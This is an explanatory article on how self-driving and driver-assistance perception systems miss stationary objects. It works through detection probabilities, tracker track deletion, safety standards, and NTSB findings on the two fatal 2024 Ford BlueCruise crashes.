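# Treating missing detections as a warning sign in autonomous perception

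## What it means when a self-driving car detects nothing

Self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems depend on perception, the software that works out what is on the road, many times a second, from camera images, laser measurements and radar echoes. Its main output is the object list, the set of detected objects it sends to the software that plans the vehicle's path. Perception can fail to report a real object, which is called a missed detection or false negative, or report an object that is not there, which is called a false alarm or false positive. Recall is the share of real objects that a detector reports under stated conditions, so a recall of 0.99 means it misses one object in a hundred.

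An empty object list usually means the road is clear, but it may also mean the system has missed something, such as a car stopped in the lane. The list looks the same in both cases. Engineers have therefore looked for other evidence, such as the state of the sensors or the behaviour of other traffic, that would let a vehicle treat an empty list as a warning. Treating every empty list as a warning could make the car brake repeatedly on clear roads and endanger the traffic behind it.

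### One stopped car, from sensor to brakes

Suppose a car has stopped in its lane on a clear day and an automated vehicle approaches it at 40 km/h. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) works through this case for a vehicle that relies on lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses. The vehicle brakes comfortably at about 2 metres per second squared, so it has to start braking about 35 metres away to stop four metres short of the car. Before that point, several components in a row have to handle the stopped car correctly, and any of them can lose it.

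Lidar pulses return from the rear of the car as a cluster of points, a camera records it as a patch of pixels, and radar estimates its distance, direction and speed from an echo. A detector, usually a neural network, turns the points or pixels into boxes, each with a class such as "car" and a confidence score. Autoware, an open-source driving system, discards boxes that score below a cut-off called the confidence threshold. Its *Perception component reference implementation design* gives this threshold as 0.35 for the standard lidar detector and 0.2 for one of the camera detectors. Depending on the configuration, further filters remove boxes with no obstacle points in them, clusters of points that lie off the lanes, and clusters that look like raindrops.

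The remaining detections go to the tracker. A track is a record that links detections of one object over time and includes an estimate of its motion. For each batch of detections, Autoware's tracker predicts where its existing tracks should be, matches the detections to them, updates the matched tracks, deletes old ones and starts new ones. The tracker also does much of the sensor fusion (combining data from cameras, radar or lidar into one estimate of the surroundings). It accepts up to twelve streams of detections, with settings for which data to trust in each. A prediction module then projects every track forward along the lanes of a map. The planner picks a path and a speed that avoid the predicted positions, and a controller applies the brakes.

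If the planner receives a list with no car on it, the lane may be clear. But a car may also be behind a truck, hidden from the cameras and lidar. Low sun, fog or dirt may have blinded the sensor. The sensor may have recorded the car but the detector failed to recognise it, perhaps because of an odd shape or load. The detector may have found the car at first, then missed it for so long that the tracker deleted the track. In the vehicle that Salay and colleagues describe, this takes nine missed frames in a row, a little under a second. Or the detector may have found the car, but a threshold or filter removed the detection.

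That last cause can be ordinary. One branch of Autoware's software removes lidar points that match a stored map, to leave only what is new. Autoware's *Perception component design* therefore requires maps without movable objects. If a parked car were left in the map by mistake, that branch would remove the points of the next car to stop in the same place.

Autoware's planner receives the object list, the obstacle points themselves, and a grid map that marks blind spots. The points don't need to be recognized as a car or anything else, so an object that every detector fails to classify can still reach the planner as obstacle points. In a design that passes on only the list, the planner cannot distinguish among the causes above.

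### Why a miss is silent

*Failing to Learn* (Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) points out that test drivers easily flag false detections because the car stops or swerves for an object that isn't there. After a miss, the car keeps going as it would on an empty road, and a passenger would notice nothing until very late. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) calls this kind of failure silent because the planner receives no explicit indication that anything is missing. The detector's own scores do not help much either. Other software can inspect the low score of a doubtful detection, but a complete miss may leave no candidate detection and therefore no score.

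Misses are also common when counted frame by frame. Yatbaz and colleagues ran a standard lidar detector on 6,019 recorded frames and checked a strip of road 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the vehicle. In 918 frames, about 15%, the detector failed to match at least one road user there. The count includes objects it found but placed more than three metres off, so outright misses were fewer. Most trackers would keep following an object through a single missed frame.

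Longer gaps in detection delay braking. In the highway simulations of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the perception system lost the car ahead for more than 0.4 seconds and then detected it again. The controller treated it as a new object, emergency braking started 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. Missed detections did more harm than any other perception error in the study. The collision rate comes from simulated scenarios, so it is weak evidence of how often such crashes happen on real roads. The delay is plausible, though, because a controller that starts afresh loses the time it had already spent on the object.

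Misses are also harder for developers to learn about than false alarms, because drivers complain to the manufacturer about phantom braking unprompted, while somebody has to look for misses. Ramanagopal and colleagues chose to work on misses partly for this reason and partly because the best detectors of the time produced far more misses than false alarms.

### How likely is it that something is there?

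Bayes' rule gives the chance that an object is present after the detector has reported nothing. Let p be the prior chance that a car stands in the lane ahead, before anyone looks at the newest sensor data. Let r be the detector's recall and f its false-alarm rate, here the chance that it reports a car when the lane is empty. There are two routes to "no detection". Either a car is there and the detector misses it, which has probability p(1 − r), or no car is there and the detector raises no false alarm, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − f). The chance that a car is there is the first as a share of both:

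P(object present | no detection) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Tracking software already does this calculation. *A Poisson multi-Bernoulli mixture filter for coexisting point and extended targets* (García-Fernández, Williams and colleagues, 2020) uses the formula, with f set to zero, to update the probability that a previously detected object still exists when a new scan contains no measurement of it. The filter also keeps a running estimate of objects that no sensor has yet detected, and after each scan it multiplies that estimate by the probability that the scan would have missed them.

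The table works the formula with f near zero. The inputs are illustrative. Nobody measured them, and a real system would need its own.

| | Clear view (r = 0.99) | Glare (r = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stretch of road (p = 0.001) | 0.00001 | 0.0007 |
| The car ahead has just swerved (p = 0.2) | 0.0025 | 0.15 |

When the object list is empty on an ordinary road in clear view, the chance that a car is there is one in 100,000, and the vehicle can reasonably drive on. After a swerve in glare, the chance is about one in seven. The risk differs by a factor of about fifteen thousand, even though the list is empty in both cases.

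A blank result multiplies the odds that a car is there by (1 − r)/(1 − f). In clear view this factor is 0.01, so one blank frame cuts the odds by a factor of a hundred. In glare it is 0.7, so any earlier reason to expect a car remains nearly as strong. *Evidence of Absence* (Xu and Sankar, 2026) builds the same dependence on the miss rate into a system that uses microphones to detect vehicles the camera cannot see. As the camera's miss rate approaches one, the absence of a visual detection "loses evidential force". The false-alarm rate matters much less. Raising f from zero to 0.05 moves the worst figure in the table only from 0.15 to 0.16.

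The prior p deserves as much attention as the recall. A driver who sees the car in front jerk sideways suspects an obstacle before seeing one. In both of the fatal Ford crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US accident investigator NTSB, a car ahead had swerved around the stationary vehicle moments earlier. The value of 0.2 for p after such a swerve is a guess. A system that used swerves as evidence would have to estimate p from recorded traffic, where drivers also change lanes abruptly for no reason.

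The recall of 0.99 is generous for a single lidar frame. Salay and colleagues tested their detector on 1,479 uncrowded frames with a car directly ahead, from daytime driving in clear summer weather in a small German city, and it missed that car in 5.2% of them. At that miss rate, the chance that a car is present after a swerve in clear view rises from 0.0025 to about 0.013. A detector's published recall is also an average over a test set, but the formula needs the recall for the specific kind of object, distance and light. A vehicle that uses its clear-weather figure while driving into low sun will underestimate the chance by a factor of about sixty.

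More frames help only if their errors are at least partly independent. If each frame in glare were an independent chance to see the car, ten blank frames would bring the 0.15 down to about 0.007. But glare that hides a car in one frame will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case where all ten frames share one cause, they provide no more information than one frame, and the answer stays at 0.15. Salay and colleagues make this distinction for the related error of misplacing a car. They allow that errors due to rain or snow can be independent from frame to frame, while errors due to the reflective surface of the car ahead recur as long as that car is there. Ten frames cover one second of driving at the frame rate in their study, and it would be a mistake to count them as ten independent observations without knowing which kind of error is present.

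### Broken components and inadequate ones

Recall can collapse because something has broken, but it can also be low when everything works as designed. The car industry handles the two cases under separate International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standards.

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in safety-related electronics, such as a lidar whose laser has lost power or a crash in the camera's processing software. Manufacturers who follow it rate each hazardous event by severity, exposure and how well people could control it, then use the rating to determine how strict the development process must be, as *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains.

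ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers working components that are not good enough for the scene, such as a fault-free camera facing a low sun or a detector that has never learned what an overturned trailer looks like. It starts from the observation that a system with no faults in the older standard's sense can still behave dangerously, and its first example of a cause is the inability to perceive the environment correctly. It calls this a functional insufficiency, and it calls the circumstance that brings about the hazard a triggering condition.

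An object list can be wrongly empty even when every component is working. A self-test can find a dead sensor or a stalled program, but it will correctly pass a camera that misses objects because it faces the sun, since the camera hasn't failed. ISO 26262-style diagnostics therefore leave a large share of misses undetected.

The boundary between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 is not sharp. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts camera, lidar and radar faults into five groups. It assigns hardware, calibration and software faults to ISO 26262 and environmental interference to ISO 21448. The fifth group is for combinations, which often fall under both standards. Heat that shifts a lidar's calibration is hard to classify because the cause is outside the sensor but the error is inside it. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could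 be considered design faults, but treats them separately because the remedies differ. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and covers departures from it. A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, adapts both standards to components that use artificial intelligence, which today include most detectors.

### Who is supposed to notice

The consequences of a missed detection depend on whether a person is watching the road. The usual scale for driving automation comes from SAE International, an engineering society, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) runs from Level 0, no driving automation, to Level 5, full automation. The level describes the feature in use, so one car can offer features at several levels. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes without the driver when it predicts an imminent collision, is outside the scale because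 it intervenes only briefly and doesn't change the driver's role.

At Level 2, partial automation, the system steers and controls speed while the human driver must watch the road. PAVE's *Handout SAE Levels* (2026), a leaflet from a public-education campaign, states that people using such features are driving, even with their feet off the pedals. NTSB adds that the driver's job includes detecting hazards and failures of the automation. So when a Level 2 system misses a car, the safeguard is a driver who notices that the vehicle is not slowing down, without any signal that it should be. SAE assigns the driver this role by design, and the driver keeps it even when not paying attention. ISO 21448, however, makes foreseeable misuse part of the manufacturer's safety work, and lists inattention at Level 2 as an example of a hazard that arises when users misunderstand a system's limits.

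At Level 3, the system drives and the human may stop watching. The human must still be available to take over upon request, according to *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. But if the system misses a stopped car and doesn't detect its error, the miss won't trigger a request. At Levels 4 and 5, the vehicle will not require anyone to take over, and the person in the driver's seat, if there is one, is a passenger. The vehicle's own software then has to recognize that an empty object list may be wrong, early enough to leave room to brake.

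## Detections discarded to avoid braking for nothing

A driving system can detect a stopped car and still ignore it because its designers decided that braking for such an uncertain detection would cause more trouble than it prevents. Ford made that choice for stationary vehicles at highway speed and says its risk assessment is in line with the rest of the industry. Two fatal crashes in early 2024 involved BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free partial automation system, and one left a detailed record of the sensors' output in the last two seconds before the crash.

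### Why a stopped car is hard to tell from a bridge

Radar measures how fast an object is approaching from the change in frequency of its echo, the Doppler effect. Subtracting the car's own speed gives the object's speed over the ground. Another moving car stands out because little else on a highway moves at 60 mph. A stopped car is harder to distinguish because its ground speed is zero, the same as that of the signs, barriers and bridge supports around it.

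The radar then has to separate the car from its surroundings by position, which is harder at long range. At 150 metres, one degree of angle spans 2.6 metres, most of the width of a lane, so a small angular error can place a roadside sign in the vehicle's path. Many car radars also measure height poorly, so an overpass can register as an object on the road. The NTSB lists overpasses and bridge abutments as typical sources of false detections, and says manufacturers may delay or withhold emergency braking for a stationary vehicle that only the radar has detected.

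A single camera has to estimate an object's distance and speed from its size in the image and how quickly that size increases. A car 1.8 metres wide spans about 0.7 degrees of the view at 150 metres, and at night little more than a pair of lights may be visible. Those lights look much the same whether the car is stopped or driving at 60 mph, until the camera is close enough for the difference in how quickly the image grows to show.

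### Ford's speed rule and its braking threshold

Both crashes involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E with a forward camera, one mid-range radar and four short-range radars. Adaptive cruise control (ACC), the part of BlueCruise that controls speed, keeps to the driver's set speed and slows down behind slower traffic. According to NTSB, Ford designed ACC not to slow for detected stationary vehicles above 65 mph (105 km/h). NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) gives the threshold as 62 mph or more. Neither document explains the difference, but both cars were travelling faster than 70 mph, above either threshold.

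The rule counts a vehicle as stationary only if the sensors have never interpreted it as moving. It therefore applies to a car that had stopped before the sensors found it, but not to one that brakes to a halt while the Ford is following it. A driver whose Ford has often slowed behind braking traffic could easily conclude that it will stop for any stopped car. The owner's manual does not correct this impression. It warns that ACC "is not a crash warning or avoidance system" but does not mention the speed rule.

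Stopping distances help explain why Ford applied the rule to cruise control. Braking at the comfortable 2 metres per second squared of the earlier example, a car needs about 210 metres to stop from 65 mph, so ACC would have to start braking at a range where the sensors are least able to distinguish a car from a sign. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes several times harder, so it can start about 50 metres from the obstacle, where the sensor data is better.

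Ford's AEB has no such speed limit for vehicles, but it brakes only when its confidence in a detection, rated from 0 to 5 using combined camera and radar data, reaches 5. The forward collision warning, which only alerts the driver, has no confidence threshold and can respond to a moving object that only the radar has detected. A false warning is annoying, but false emergency braking at 70 mph could cause a rear-end crash.

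Hands-free BlueCruise works at up to 80 mph, and the hands-on version works at up to 113 mph. Above 65 mph, ACC will not brake for a vehicle it has never detected moving, so the only automatic protection left is AEB at its highest confidence level. Drivers can switch AEB off and keep using BlueCruise, although neither driver in these crashes had done so.

### San Antonio

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E was travelling east in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, with BlueCruise in hands-free mode. A 1999 Honda CR-V had stopped in the same lane. The Ford hit it at 74.7 mph, about 5 mph over the speed limit, and the Honda's driver died. Neither the Ford nor its driver had braked or steered to avoid the Honda. The NTSB could not establish why the Honda had stopped, but its driver's blood alcohol was probably nearly four times the Texas legal limit.

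The conditions were good for a highway at night. The road was dry, straight and lit, and the Honda was in view for about 1,300 feet (400 metres), or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. At least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. One bulb had a stretched filament, which happens when a hot filament is jolted, and police found a hazard light still flashing.

The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the road three times, for a total of one second. Ford's driver-monitoring camera gives an alert after five continuous seconds of looking away, but a 0.2-second glance at the road restarts the count. It alerted him 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, but classified him as attentive during the final five seconds.

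Much less is known about what the car detected. The module that should have saved the camera images and sensor-fusion data recorded nothing. Ford suggested that the impact may have cut its power. Data from the airbag module show that AEB was switched on but never requested braking, which NTSB takes to mean that the system detected no hazard ahead. Without the fusion data, nobody can tell whether the sensors missed the Honda or registered something that the software then rejected.

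### Philadelphia

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, another Mach-E in hands-free mode was driving north in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in that lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The crash killed both of the other drivers, one of whom was standing beside the Elantra while the other was getting out of it.

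NTSB estimates that the Ford's driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, above the legal limit of 0.08. She was probably also using a phone. An image from the driver-monitoring camera shows her holding a dark rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. The monitor had classified her as attentive with high confidence. When investigators put a test driver in the same position, looking at a phone, it classified his gaze as directed at the windshield.

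This time the module saved its data. Five times a second, starting two seconds before impact, it recorded the lead vehicle, meaning the one the system took to be ahead in its own lane.

| Seconds before impact | Ford's speed (mph) | Lead vehicle reported by fusion | Type | Confidence (5 needed to brake) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 71.1 | 71 m ahead, 4.65 m to the right | Moving | 0 |
| 1.8 | 71.0 | 71 m ahead, 5.05 m to the right | Moving | 0 |
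| 1.6 to 0.6 | 70.7 to 71.5 | No vehicle | Moving (default) | 0 |
| 0.4 | 71.7 | 15 m ahead, 0.45 m to the left | Stationary | 0 |
| 0.2 | 72.0 | 8 m ahead, 0.75 m to the left | Stationary | 0 |
| 0 | 72.3 | 0 m ahead, 0.95 m to the left | Stationary | 0 |

The vehicle in the first two rows was probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars. It was in the centre lane, slightly farther from the Ford than the Elantra, which was then about 64 metres away. The fusion system had not reported the Elantra as the lead vehicle.

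For the next six readings, the system reported no vehicle. The word "Moving" in those rows is the default the software enters when it detects no vehicle or other designated object within 150 metres. Someone who read that column alone might wrongly think the Ford was following moving traffic.

The Ford also gained 1.6 mph in the last 1.2 seconds, although nobody was pressing the accelerator. NTSB treats the speed as steady and does not discuss the rise. ACC returns to its set speed when the path ahead appears clear, so it may have sped the Ford up after losing the lead vehicle, but the change is too small to confirm this.

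The camera did capture the Elantra. The module saved one forward image per second, at only 120 by 160 pixels. The image from one second before impact shows a car about 30 metres ahead in the lane and what appears to be a person beside it. At that moment the fusion system was reporting "No vehicle". The failure therefore came after the image was captured, in the software that interprets it or combines it with the radar. The indicators for a blocked camera also read normal, so a check for dirt or obstruction would not have revealed the problem.

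The fusion system first reported a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, at 15 metres. The camera system still detected no threat, so the NTSB thinks the detection most likely came from the radar. The detection's confidence was 0, and AEB did nothing. The system requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for any driver to react, and the data do not show whether the warning was given.

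The Genesis also scored 0 while the system was reporting its position, so a system can apparently locate a vehicle and still give it the lowest score for braking. The zero is therefore not necessarily an estimate that no car was there. Ford describes the requirement as certainty that a detected object is a hazard, and NTSB likewise writes of low confidence that the stationary vehicle "represented a threat".

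The threshold of 5 also doesn't fully explain this crash. NTSB assumes elsewhere that a car like this takes 0.2 seconds to build up full braking and then slows at 1 g (9.8 metres per second squared). On those figures, braking as soon as the stationary vehicle appeared in the data would have reduced the impact speed by only 4 or 5 mph. The Ford needed to detect the Elantra more than a second earlier. Even then, the speed rule would have kept ACC from responding, and AEB would still have needed a confidence of 5.

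Investigators don't know whether the radar picked up the Elantra earlier. The Ford tracked several objects, but its module saved data only on the lead vehicle, so it would not have recorded an earlier echo that the software dismissed as a sign or barrier. NTSB now wants NHTSA to require cars with partial automation to record data. Its minimum list covers driver alerts, system faults and cases where a system would not engage or activate. The list does not expressly include detections that a filter removed, which is the information investigators lacked here.

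### What the swerving cars could have told the system

The earlier calculation treated a swerve by the car ahead as a reason to suspect an obstacle. The two crashes differ in how much evidence of that kind the Fords could have had.

The driver who avoided the Honda in San Antonio was in a Chevrolet Cruze. She said she changed lanes faster than usual but did not "jerk" the car, and then saw the crash in her mirror. Her estimates of the time between the two ranged from 5 to 15 seconds, which at 74.7 mph puts the Ford about 167 to 500 metres from the Honda when she changed lanes. None of the Ford's systems recorded the Cruze. NTSB concludes that the Ford was not directly behind the Cruze and that this was not a "cut-out", in which a car ahead moves aside and suddenly reveals a stopped one. The Honda had been in plain view for some time. A monitor that watched for swerves might have detected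 nothing, and better detection of the Honda itself would have helped more.

The Philadelphia evidence is stronger. The Ford's data included the Genesis, and NTSB calls that driver's evasive action "a significant cue of a potential hazard" for an attentive human. The two readings, a fifth of a second apart, show the Genesis moving 0.4 metres to the right, or about 2 metres per second. That is quick for a lane change, but two readings on a curve are weak evidence. The data begin with the Genesis already in the next lane, so NTSB could not determine when it changed lanes or whether this was a cut-out.

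There was enough time for braking or a warning to help. Under NTSB's braking assumptions, a car at 71 mph stops in about 58 metres. The Elantra was 64 metres away when the data begin, so full braking at that moment would have stopped the Ford just short of it. Full braking half a second later would still have cut the impact speed to about 31 mph. These are best cases, because no designer would want full braking every time a car ahead changes lanes quickly. But the swerve had begun before the first reading, and a system that used the swerve as evidence could have started with a milder response, such as an alert or slowing down.

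A lead vehicle swerved out of the lane, and the system went from reporting that vehicle to reporting nothing. That sequence was also a reason to check the lane more closely, but BlueCruise held its speed as it would have on a clear road.

### Ford's defence and the probable causes

Ford told NTSB that it has the speed rule because the sensors may mistake signs, overpasses or bridge abutments for stationary vehicles, and because sudden braking without cause endangers the traffic behind. It said that long range brings "a greater probability of an incorrect target selection", and that its software balances that risk against the risk of not braking. Ford also said it would not expect the current generation of radar and camera systems to have enough confidence to brake for a stationary vehicle at high speed, at night and with other cars manoeuvring nearby.

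Testing offers some support for this. The Mach-E did well in the standard emergency-braking tests, but the fastest test with a stopped car ahead was run at about 50 mph. The NTSB concludes that both crashes were probably beyond the capabilities of the Ford's collision-avoidance systems, though a new federal standard that applies to most cars from September 2029 covers such conditions. A car that braked hard for overpasses at 75 mph would be dangerous, and Ford was right to guard against that.

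The defence is weaker for BlueCruise as a whole. If the sensors cannot reliably identify a stopped car at 75 mph, Ford could have set a lower top speed for hands-free driving and told drivers about the rule. Instead, it offered hands-free driving at speeds where it did not expect its sensors to identify a stopped car at night, and relied on the driver to spot one.

Late or partial braking would also have been useful. The NTSB calculates that if AEB had engaged 146 feet (45 metres) from the Honda in San Antonio, the impact speed would have dropped from 74 mph to about 39 mph. According to a study of US crash data that the NTSB cites, the probability of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at the higher speed and under 1% at the lower. The benefit in Philadelphia is harder to estimate, since one victim was on foot and the other was halfway out of his car.

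NTSB's probable causes centre on the drivers. In San Antonio, the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond to the Honda because of distraction from overreliance on the automation. The contributing factors were the inability of the Ford's systems to detect and respond to the stationary Honda, and the Honda's position in the lane. In Philadelphia, the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because of alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distraction, likely from her phone. The contributing factors were her speed and Ford's decision to let BlueCruise run without its speed-limit function.

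The factors listed for the Philadelphia crash do not include the late detection of the Elantra, although this is the crash where the data document it. The reason may be that the Ford was traveling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, well beyond what anyone had tested. The NTSB judges that at 45 mph the Ford would have been more likely to warn the driver earlier or reduce the severity of the crash. An attentive driver at that speed would have had a clear view for nearly eight seconds.

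The recommendations have the same emphasis. NTSB asks Ford to keep AEB switched on whenever BlueCruise is running, to limit speeding and to improve the driver monitor. It does not ask Ford to remove the rule about stationary vehicles. The closest it comes is asking the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that would base the top speed of partial automation on what the whole system can do. Those guidelines would leave the rule in place but keep drivers from using the system at speeds where the rule matters most.

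### The regulator's investigation

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in April 2024 after confirming that BlueCruise was engaged just before both crashes. In January 2025 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA25001), which covers an estimated 129,222 Mach-Es from model years 2021 to 2024. This stage must come before a possible recall, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates probe into Ford's BlueCruise following fatal crashes*.

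By then NHTSA had collected reports of 32 crashes and 2,004 reports without a crash, involving BlueCruise cars and other Fords with a related hands-on system. Only some of these reports concern stopped vehicles. Apart from the two fatal crashes, NHTSA identified four frontal collisions with a stopped or slow vehicle or another stationary object in the lane, two of them involving Mach-Es with BlueCruise. It also found that in the reports without a crash, owners often wrote that they had expected the car to slow for a stopped or slow vehicle, but that it did not until they braked hard or the emergency system intervened. This fits the speed rule, but the owners' reports are not enough to determine whether the rule, poor detection or something else was responsible each time.

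The latest known step is NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025), a letter to Ford dated 18 June. NHTSA asks Ford to identify every design decision that restricts braking based on the car's speed or the type of hazard. For each one, Ford must give the engineering justification, including for its choice of speed thresholds, and list the alternatives it considered and any changes since. NHTSA also asks how ambient light, lit tail lights and flashing hazard lights affect the system's response to an object in the lane. No later closing notice or recall is known, so the current status of EA25001 is uncertain.

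BlueCruise drivers passed one billion hands-free miles in autumn 2026, according to Dnistran's *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. Ford now sells version 1.4, but the cars in the two crashes had version 1.0. We cannot calculate a reliable crash rate from the mileage because Ford does not always hear about crashes. It learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks afterward, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month afterward, when NTSB called. The driving data these cars sent to Ford did not include whether an airbag had deployed.

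### Other vehicles that hit things in their path

NTSB's investigations of partial automation began with a fatal 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, involving a Tesla using Autopilot. Another fatal crash followed in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019. In both, the car hit a truck crossing the highway. In every partial automation investigation before the Ford crashes, NTSB listed driver inattention due to overreliance on the automation among the probable causes.

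At Williston, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes, and the system had detected the driver's hands turning the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The NTSB then told six manufacturers to block their systems on unsuitable roads and to find a better way of checking that drivers were paying attention. Ford was not among them because it did not yet sell partial automation, but its BlueCruise system later had both safeguards. BlueCruise allows hands-free driving only on mapped highways and watches the driver's eyes with a camera. Both Ford crashes happened on approved highways, with drivers whom the camera rated attentive. The safeguards improved on Autopilot's, but they did not make up for the system's failure to respond to a stopped car.

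In September 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into the same kind of crash involving comma.ai, which sells add-on driver-assistance devices that run its openpilot software. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports five collisions with stopped or slow vehicles in the car's own lane. The investigation covers about 30,000 devices. NHTSA has confirmed that the system was in use in several of the crashes, and its early review suggests that openpilot may not have adequately detected or responded to the vehicles. The Philadelphia data could not fully separate a failure to detect from a failure to respond.

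Driverless cars have also hit stationary objects. Waymo, a driverless taxi company, issued a recall in 2024 over a collision with a utility pole and another in 2025 over collisions with gates and chains.

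## Objects that are detected and then lost

In Philadelphia, the Ford did not report a stationary vehicle until 0.4 seconds before impact. A system can also detect an obstacle in time and then lose it, either because the detector misses it for too many frames in a row or because the software discards its record of the obstacle. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before hitting and killing her, but its software repeatedly discarded the history of her movement.

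### How a track begins and ends

Trackers wait before starting a track, because otherwise a single false alarm would become an obstacle. They also wait before deleting one, because otherwise a real car would disappear from the tracker's output whenever the detector missed it for one frame.

A new track is usually tentative at first. Under one common rule, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes, a tracker confirms a track only after a set number of detections within the last few frames. The tracker in *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (2026) confirms a track after at least five matched detections and half a second, and reports only confirmed tracks.

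The tracker uses an object's last known position and velocity to predict where it should be in each new frame. If a stopped car is 30 metres ahead and the gap is closing at 11 metres per second, the car should be 28.9 metres ahead a tenth of a second later. If the tracker finds no detection near that position, it keeps the predicted position, widens the margin of error and lowers the track's score, which engineers call coasting.

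Coasting works well for short gaps. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) examines gaps in which a detector's score for an object drops for one frame and recovers in the next. Almost any tracker can bridge a gap that short. After a longer gap, the tracker deletes the track. The night-time highway tracker deletes a confirmed track after half a second without a detection and a tentative one after 0.2 seconds.

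Some trackers are slower to delete a track when detections go missing. *Multi-Object Tracking based on Imaging Radar 3D Object Detection* (2024) contrasts the usual method of counting missed frames with that of SimpleTrack, a tracker that lets a low-confidence detection prevent an existing track from being deleted. Such a detection may be a poor reason to start a track, but it is better evidence when it appears where the tracker expected a car.

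*Immortal Tracker* (2021) keeps predicting the positions of objects that have disappeared from view. It reports that, in a large set of Waymo recordings, deleting tracks too early caused 99.9% of the cases in which one established tracker gave a vehicle a new identity. That figure covers only vehicles that received a second track, so it does not show how often a planner would have lost a car it needed to brake for.

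### What the planner learns from a deletion

The baseline tracker in *3D Multi-Object Tracking* (2019) treats every track without a matching detection as an object that may be leaving the scene, so it waits a set number of frames and then deletes the track. If the detector loses a car that is still ahead, the planner receives the same object list as it would if the car had turned off the road. An autonomous vehicle that was braking for the car may then speed up. A monitor can look for tracks that end where a real car could not have left the scene.

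If the detector finds the car again, the tracker may have to start over. The baseline tracker gives a new track a speed of zero, however fast the object was moving before. The highway tracker would not report the car for another half second, in which a vehicle at 70 mph covers about 16 metres. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* shows the effect of such delays in the simulations described earlier, in which the car ahead vanished and returned. The minimum time to collision fell from 1.9 seconds to 0.7. In stop-and-go traffic, collisions were rarer, but the vehicle came within a metre of the car ahead in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% when perception worked normally.

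### Nine misses, then five more

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) gives an example in which the tracker loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. The example uses the vehicle from the study by Salay and colleagues, and at its rate of ten frames per second, the 14 misses take 1.4 seconds.

During the first nine misses, the track coasts and the vehicle keeps braking. In the worst case, the track disappears when the stopped car is 19.65 metres away and the vehicle has slowed from 40 km/h to about 29. The planner then treats the lane as clear, and the vehicle accelerates as hard as it can. After 0.48 seconds, or five frames, it is travelling at about 34 km/h and can no longer stop in time, even if the car is detected again and the vehicle brakes fully.

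The margin of five frames applies only to that vehicle. Its hardest braking is 2.86 metres per second squared, less than a third of what NTSB assumed for the Fords. A vehicle with stronger brakes could recover from a longer gap in detection.

### Why misses come in runs

The risk of fourteen misses in a row depends on whether each miss is independent of the last. The illustrative numbers in this table assume that the detector misses the car in 10% of frames.

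| | Misses are independent | Each miss makes the next 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Nine misses in a row (track lost) | 1 in a billion | about 4% |
| Fourteen misses in a row (crash) | 1 in 100 trillion | about 2.5% |

If nine misses are independent and each has a probability of 0.1, the probability of all nine is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. If the probability of a miss rises to 0.9 after the first one, the probability of all nine is 0.1 × 0.9⁸, or about 0.043.

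Both detectors can have a recall of 0.9. The second can miss 10% of frames on average even if it misses only about 1% of the time after a successful detection. A test that only counts missed frames would therefore rate the two as equal, although one loses the track far more often. Developers need to measure how long the gaps last as well as how many frames the detector misses.

Salay and colleagues assumed in their safety calculation that misses in different frames are independent. They used upper estimates of the miss rate, 6.7% in uncrowded scenes and 11% in crowded ones, and an approach of up to 55 frames. They calculated an overall chance of about 1 in 10,000 of at least fourteen misses during an approach. They acknowledged that the assumption suits typical cars but not unusual ones, because a detector that misses an odd-looking car once will probably miss it in every later frame.

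Salvi and colleagues did not need the assumption because they counted every missed stopped car as a crash. Their figure for the same step of the calculation is about 23%. Part of the difference arises because they used a different detector, which works on camera images, in more varied weather. Their approach is also deliberately pessimistic, and the estimate of 1 in 10,000 is too optimistic for the cars that are hardest to detect.

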